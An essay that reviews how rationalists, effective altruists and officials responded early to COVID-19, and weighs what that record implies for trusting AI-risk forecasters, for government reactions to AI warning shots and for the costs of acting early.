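Being early is of limited use if the advice is bad. *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview with Gregory Lewis, who had trained as a doctor, ran a biosecurity research group at Oxford and had long been active in EA. He thought EAs had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" compared with most people, especially most non-experts, and that their overall record was to their credit. He also said that much of their discussion had been so obnoxious and stupid that he was considering whether to stop calling himself an EA.

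Lewis complained mainly about overconfidence. People would recommend a measure because countries that had adopted it had smaller epidemics, or because cases fell after one country tried it, even though that country was trying many other measures at the same time. They worked out points about estimating death rates that were already in most textbooks, and berated the British government for not realising that hospitals would be overwhelmed. Lewis read SAGE's papers and judged that the group had been weeks ahead of EAs in the considerations it was weighing, though not in its case numbers. He allowed that the critics may have been right about suppressing the virus, but only by luck. He doubted that many of his listeners would admire Donald Trump's judgment if Trump's wish to reopen the economy turned out to be correct.

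Lewis has a point about process, but some of his own advice now looks wrong. He was wary of EAs who urged everyone to wear cloth masks, partly because he believed the virus spread mostly by contact. Osterholm had written in February that it spread through the air, and later research supported him. Lewis also objected to people buying protective equipment that hospitals would need. Howie Lempel, his interviewer, admitted trying to get a mask in January and feeling bad about it afterwards. Lewis's objection could also apply to Falkovich's respirators.

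Writing on the EA Forum in late 2025, Lewis was still fairly sure that rationalists and EAs had done better than the general population. He found it much harder to say whether they had done better than the authorities, because the answer depended heavily on which mistakes one counted. Public health bodies had been wrong about how the virus spread, but early on some rationalists had invented procedures for sterilising their groceries, and EA offices had put up copper tape.

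Falkovich's later record is mixed, by his own account. He spent much of March 2020 reading about hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that people hoped would treat COVID, and decided that this had mostly been a waste of time. In June he used calculations to argue that people could safely meet small groups of friends, and readers who had called him a genius in February now called him irresponsible. In December he predicted a relatively high chance of a huge wave of infections the next spring from a new variant. He thought he had been right about the importance of new variants, but he had underestimated the vaccines, and a commenter had done the vaccine arithmetic better. The post also encouraged people to buy options that ended up worthless, though at least one reader made money by selling during an unrelated dip in the market. Falkovich concluded that playing a COVID expert on the internet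 was not a reliable way for him to do much good.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew a lesson from the early weeks that was more flattering to the rationalists. On 4 February a friend asked him how worried she should be, and he replied within two minutes that ordinary flu was the much greater risk for now. By the end of March both her parents had COVID. In *On "armchair epidemiology"*, Aaronson apologised to her and wrote the email he wished he had sent. It told her, in capital letters, to ignore official pronouncements and listen to "contrarian, rationalist nerds and tech tycoons", among them Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and Bill Gates. He added the next day that he had lost faith in health agencies but gained faith in his ability to recognise people with good judgment, whether or not they were experts.

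Aaronson thought his own failure was more emotional than intellectual. By mid-to-late February he accepted that millions might die, but he took a few more weeks to act as if he believed it. One of his readers similarly had trouble accepting a calculation. On 9 March the reader worked out that 3 million people would die if everyone in the US caught the virus and 1% died, but thought that sounded crazy, so publicly guessed 30,000 instead. About 350,000 Americans died of COVID that year, so the guess was too low by a factor of about twelve and the original calculation was too high by a factor of nearly nine.

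Another commenter, David Karger, asked how many of the supposedly unreliable people had turned out to be wrong about the virus, since in any large group of contrarians somebody will guess correctly. Aaronson replied that those who had been wrong should get no extra trust, or should lose some. That is a sensible rule for deciding whom to believe next time, but it doesn't answer Karger's question about how the whole group had done. Aaronson's imaginary email leaves out Elon Musk, but on 4 February his friend could not have known to leave him out.

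## What can early action on COVID teach about acting on AI risk?

Early action on COVID gives people some reason to listen to those who warn about AI, but it is a poor guide to when AI will change their lives or what they should do about it. Three arguments connect the two cases. The first, the track-record argument, is that people who were right about COVID deserve more trust about AI. The second is that AI today is at the stage the virus had reached in February 2020. The third is that governments will probably handle AI badly, because they handled COVID badly despite plenty of warning. People often switch between these arguments, though each could be right while the others are wrong.

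### Does being right about COVID earn trust on AI?

Anyone who prepared early for COVID had to take a small chance of disaster seriously, understand exponential growth and put up with looking odd. The same habits would help with AI. Most people can't check the technical arguments about AI, so they also have to decide whom to believe. The claim that rationalists were early on COVID is only partly true, since many specialists were ahead of them. Even being exactly right about COVID wouldn't answer Karger's question about how often people who make such calls are wrong.

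A small example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose Alice warned about COVID and now warns about AI. She may be discerning, in which case she warns about 80% of real dangers and 10% of false ones, or she may be an alarmist who warns about 95% of both. A listener who knows nothing of her record thinks the two equally likely, and puts the chance of an AI disaster at 10% before hearing her. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives these results:

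| What the listener knows about Alice | Chance she is discerning | Chance of an AI disaster, given her warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 16% |
| She warned about COVID | 46% | 15% |
| She warned about COVID and kept quiet during one false scare | 94% | 37% |
| She warned about COVID and about one false scare | 8% | 11% |

Her COVID warning slightly lowers the chance that she is discerning, because an alarmist was even more likely to give it. Her silence during a false scare raises that chance a lot, because a discerning person stays quiet 90% of the time and an alarmist only 5%.

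The COVID warning would be stronger evidence that Alice is discerning if the listener suspected her of complacency. If the listener thought she was equally likely to be discerning or to be someone who warns about only 20% of real dangers, the warning would raise the chance that she is discerning to 80%. But critics rarely accuse people who worry about AI of complacency.

Falkovich seems to have understood this, because he reminded regular readers that he was not prone to getting sucked into panics. They could check years of his posts to see whether he had stayed quiet during false alarms. Nobody has checked the record of the rationalist community as a whole in this way. *How we failed*, an EA Forum post about the community's mistakes during the pandemic, gives some evidence of excessive caution, which it calls anecdotal. It describes members as slow to return to fairly safe activities, such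 as those outdoors, even after full vaccination.

One reader replied to Bouchard's audit by complaining that people treat "EAs predicted X" as a single credential, and wanted similar audits of what the movement had said about cryptocurrency, prediction markets and the progress of language models. The reader also distinguished spotting a broad risk from getting dates or mechanisms right. Bouchard replied that in her experience most such claims came from selective memory, and that people should publish specific, dated predictions in advance. In the comments on *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?*, she added that the community needs a control group, such as computer science students at Berkeley who have never heard of LessWrong. Without one, a good record might reflect only education and an interest in numbers.

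A record of forecasts about AI itself would be better evidence, and Dylan Matthews bases his trust on such a record in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026). In 2015 Matthews, then a journalist, attended an effective altruism conference and wrote an article for Vox worrying that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from helping the poor. He now says he was extremely wrong. He had reasoned, in part, that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding. People who trusted the stock market in February 2020 made much the same inference about COVID.

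Matthews cites predictions for 2025 that two AI analysts, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, made at the end of 2024. He found the predictions very accurate, except that both analysts greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and when Matthews wrote, spending was on course for $650–700 billion. These forecasts were specific enough to be proved wrong, and most of the errors Matthews mentions were underestimates.

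Matthews's evidence is still selective. He remembers meeting Chris Olah, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris at the conference, all of whom became influential in AI, but says he doesn't remember everyone he met. He also works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risk. More importantly, predicting how fast AI will improve is different from predicting that it will escape human control, and Matthews recognises this. He still doubts that AI will make the economy grow by 30% a year, but he is now extremely sceptical of such predictions rather than dismissing them outright. That is about as much trust as the forecasts justify, and his argument barely depends on COVID.

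### Is this February 2020 for AI?

In a comment on Falkovich's post, Sammy Martin called the pandemic partly a test run for how people would feel and react when facing a real existential risk, meaning one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. He did not think COVID was such a risk, but he thought living through it was useful practice. This seems right, and the comparison does not depend on AI behaving like a virus.

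Six years later, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, made a bolder comparison in *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). He asks readers to recall February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed to have spent too long in a weird corner of the internet. He thinks AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase, and that what follows will be much bigger than COVID. The essay has reportedly been viewed more than 80 million times, according to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*.

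The analogy's main strength is that some people do see a change before others. Shumer says he can describe an app to an AI, leave his computer for four hours and come back to finished work. He thinks most people haven't noticed this change because they use free versions that are more than a year behind the best ones. He advises people to pay $20 a month for a better model, experiment with it for an hour a day, save money and be careful about debt. Both he and Falkovich suggest modest steps that people can take on their own, but Shumer works in the industry whose products he recommends.

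Shumer is writing about jobs, though. His advice to learn to use AI may help people keep their jobs for longer, but it doesn't reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe.

The podcaster John Coogan agrees that people outside the industry should hear about AI but hates the comparison to COVID. In *AI Is Not Covid*, he points out that infections follow a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens as the virus runs out of people to infect. This is true, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide early, when logistic and exponential curves look alike. He also thinks AI has far more room to grow than a virus does, which if anything supports Shumer.

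His better objection is that AI will affect people unevenly and give them time to adjust. Anyone could catch COVID, so it made sense to warn everybody. But patients still want a human surgeon, and parents aren't ready to leave their children with a robot. One reader of his piece called AI a reverse COVID, because people who work with their hands or face to face have the least to worry about. Shumer himself expects the disruption to take one to five years. COVID changed daily life within weeks, but most office workers still have their jobs ten months after Shumer's essay.

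Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, argues that COVID spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI's spread depends on markets, regulation and slow purchasing departments. That is a good reason to expect offices to change gradually. Pavón also says that nobody needed a 5,000-word essay to be convinced that COVID was real, but in February 2020 many people did need something like it, which is why Falkovich wrote his post.

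The two cases also differ in what people can measure. Falkovich could point to a count of infections outside China that doubled every five days, and infections lead fairly directly to deaths. AI researchers mostly measure what models can do. In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, compared doubts about AI progress with the early doubts about COVID. He extrapolated the length of the tasks that models could finish, and predicted that they would work alone for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. Even if such a forecast is accurate, people can't tell from it whether a model that works for eight hours is dangerous, because that also depends on what the model will try to do and whether people can stop it.

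For a pandemic, that further argument came from experience. Epidemiologists had studied the 1918 flu and SARS and knew roughly what happens when a virus with a given death rate infects a given share of the population. No AI has taken control from humanity, so people who disagree about how likely this is have no past cases to consult.

People don't even agree that the change is bad. Nine days after Shumer's essay, Chilson and Frazier (2026), two policy researchers who favour wider use of AI, published a reply, *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing …*. They argue that starting with a pandemic that killed millions is bound to frighten people and push legislators to restrict a useful technology. One of their examples of its usefulness is a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's fatal illness and find experts who could treat him. They unfairly say that Shumer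 wants people to be preppers rather than creators, when he mostly tells them to use AI. But their disagreement with him has no real counterpart in February 2020, when even a reader who told Martin that millions of deaths would be "kind of 'meh'" beside the yearly toll of air pollution didn't want more of the virus.

### Do governments respond to warnings?

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna argued that a pandemic may be a better model for how governments behave than for how AI develops. In a slow takeoff, AI improves gradually, so people can learn from problems in weaker systems before building stronger ones. Many researchers expected this to be safer than a sudden jump, but Krakovna was not sure, because countries had the same advantages with COVID. They had SARS to learn from and a clear warning in January,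 yet many wasted February, and some articles were still comparing the virus to flu in March.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick enough for AI if people had several years. He also thought the problems that make AI systems pursue the wrong goals would look much the same in weak systems as in strong ones, so researchers could solve them in advance. Shah had first argued that COVID was harder because it brought many new problems, but when another commenter objected, he conceded that governments had also failed at problems they already understood.

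Matthew Barnett, who had warned about COVID in January, thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly after years of not mattering. The comparison is clearly useful only under the conditions that Kulveit and technicalities (2022) set out in *Hinges and crises*: the crisis must last weeks or years, governments must have a role, the danger must be at least partly visible, and the public must be involved. If an AI could go from harmless to unstoppable in a few hours, how health ministries handled COVID would be irrelevant.

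Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drew the most pessimistic lesson. He doubted some people's hope that governments will act on AI after a warning shot, meaning a limited disaster or near miss that shows a larger danger is real. In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists to try to improve policy on biological risks, as practice for AI. He thought a good test was whether the world would ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. A pandemic had just killed millions of people, and by his account only a handful of researchers wanted to continue the research. Yet in 2022 he reported that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". He expected governments to do even worse on AI, because it has enormous economic interests behind it and the case against it is more abstract.

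Several people on the EA Forum thought Soares was reading too much into one failure. They pointed out that governments had dealt with the Y2K computer bug, helped to secure the former Soviet Union's nuclear weapons and set up a system for tracking asteroids. One commenter asked what the "valiant effort" Soares described had consisted of. Another said that activists expect to spend six to ten years getting a major law passed, so two years of disappointment proved little. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any problem governments had solved, and that a plan shouldn't depend on governments doing better than they ever have.

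In May 2025 President Trump acted on the issue Soares had chosen, ordering a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. The order fell short of the global ban Soares had in mind and came more than five years after the pandemic began, but it suggests that he judged the test too early.

COVID also gives a mixed picture of what governments will do in an emergency. Kulveit and technicalities list measures that went from unthinkable to real within weeks, including closed borders, long stay-at-home orders and unconditional payments to much of the population. In Britain, the lack of a plan B when the government decided to act was more of a problem than any refusal to act. Soares's argument therefore applies best to prevention. Governments may take drastic measures once people are dying, but that won't help if the first serious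 AI disaster can't be reversed.

A near miss may also fail to persuade anyone. Gwern, a writer on AI, calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible has happened, so some people will see a warning where others see a minor bug. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* says the arrival of ChatGPT changed its author's plans only because the author had spent years working out what such an event would mean. *Preparing for a warning shot* says almost nobody is deciding in advance how to respond to one. If these writers are right, people who expect a warning shot to make governments act should already be drafting the laws they would want passed the week after it.

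### The price of acting early

Falkovich's readers didn't have to wait for a government. A month's supplies cost $100 by his estimate, and Metaculus gave a 19% chance of billions of infections. If the supplies were useless in every other case, buying them would pay whenever

0.19 × loss averted > $100,

that is, whenever they would avert more than about $526 of loss in a disaster. This means the loss that the supplies themselves would prevent, not everything the pandemic might cost the buyer. The day before Falkovich published, Greenberg (2020) quoted a forecast with a 9% chance of at least a billion infections, which raises the threshold to about $1,111. But people can eat the food whether or not there is a pandemic. If $80 of the $100 goes on things they would have bought anyway, only $20 is at risk, and at 19% the threshold falls to $105. Avoiding one bad illness is probably worth more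 than that.

No purchase protects a household from an AI catastrophe in this way. The measures that might help are collective. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* mentions moving people and money away from very large models, and halting some kinds of work until researchers are confident it is safe. A researcher who stops alone gives up a salary and hardly changes the risk. If enough researchers stop, everyone benefits, including those who keep working, so each researcher has a reason to leave the stopping to others.

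The economist Charles Jones has tried to work out how much a whole country should pay. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, begins with COVID, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in economic activity in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. The harder question is how much of the risk money can remove. For a rough lower bound, he multiplies three numbers:

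0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

The 0.01 means that spending 1% more would reduce the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The 1% is the chance of extinction, and 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The result is roughly 1.8% of GDP, or about $1,500 per person each year. His full model, with more optimistic assumptions about what spending can achieve, gives 15.8%.

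Jones says that the comparison with COVID has many limits, and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount to spend on the pandemic. The 0.01 is probably the most uncertain of his three numbers. In March 2020 people knew that staying at home would reduce infections, but no one has comparable evidence about what a billion dollars of AI safety research would do. He accepts that spending isn't worthwhile if the risk is low and money does little to reduce it, and many sceptics believe both.

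Slowing AI down could also lead to more deaths. In earlier work, Jones found that if AI reduces mortality, it can be worth accepting fairly large risks to get it. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will therefore see a long pause as itself dangerous. Falkovich's precautions had no such drawback, except that they included respirators that hospitals might have needed.

For an individual, the nearest equivalent to his early start is probably a change of career. Matthews admires the people he met in 2015 for betting much of their working lives on AI before most institutions took it seriously. They turned out to be right, but they risked much more than someone who stocks up on a month of beans, and anyone who changes career and turns out to be wrong will not get those years back.
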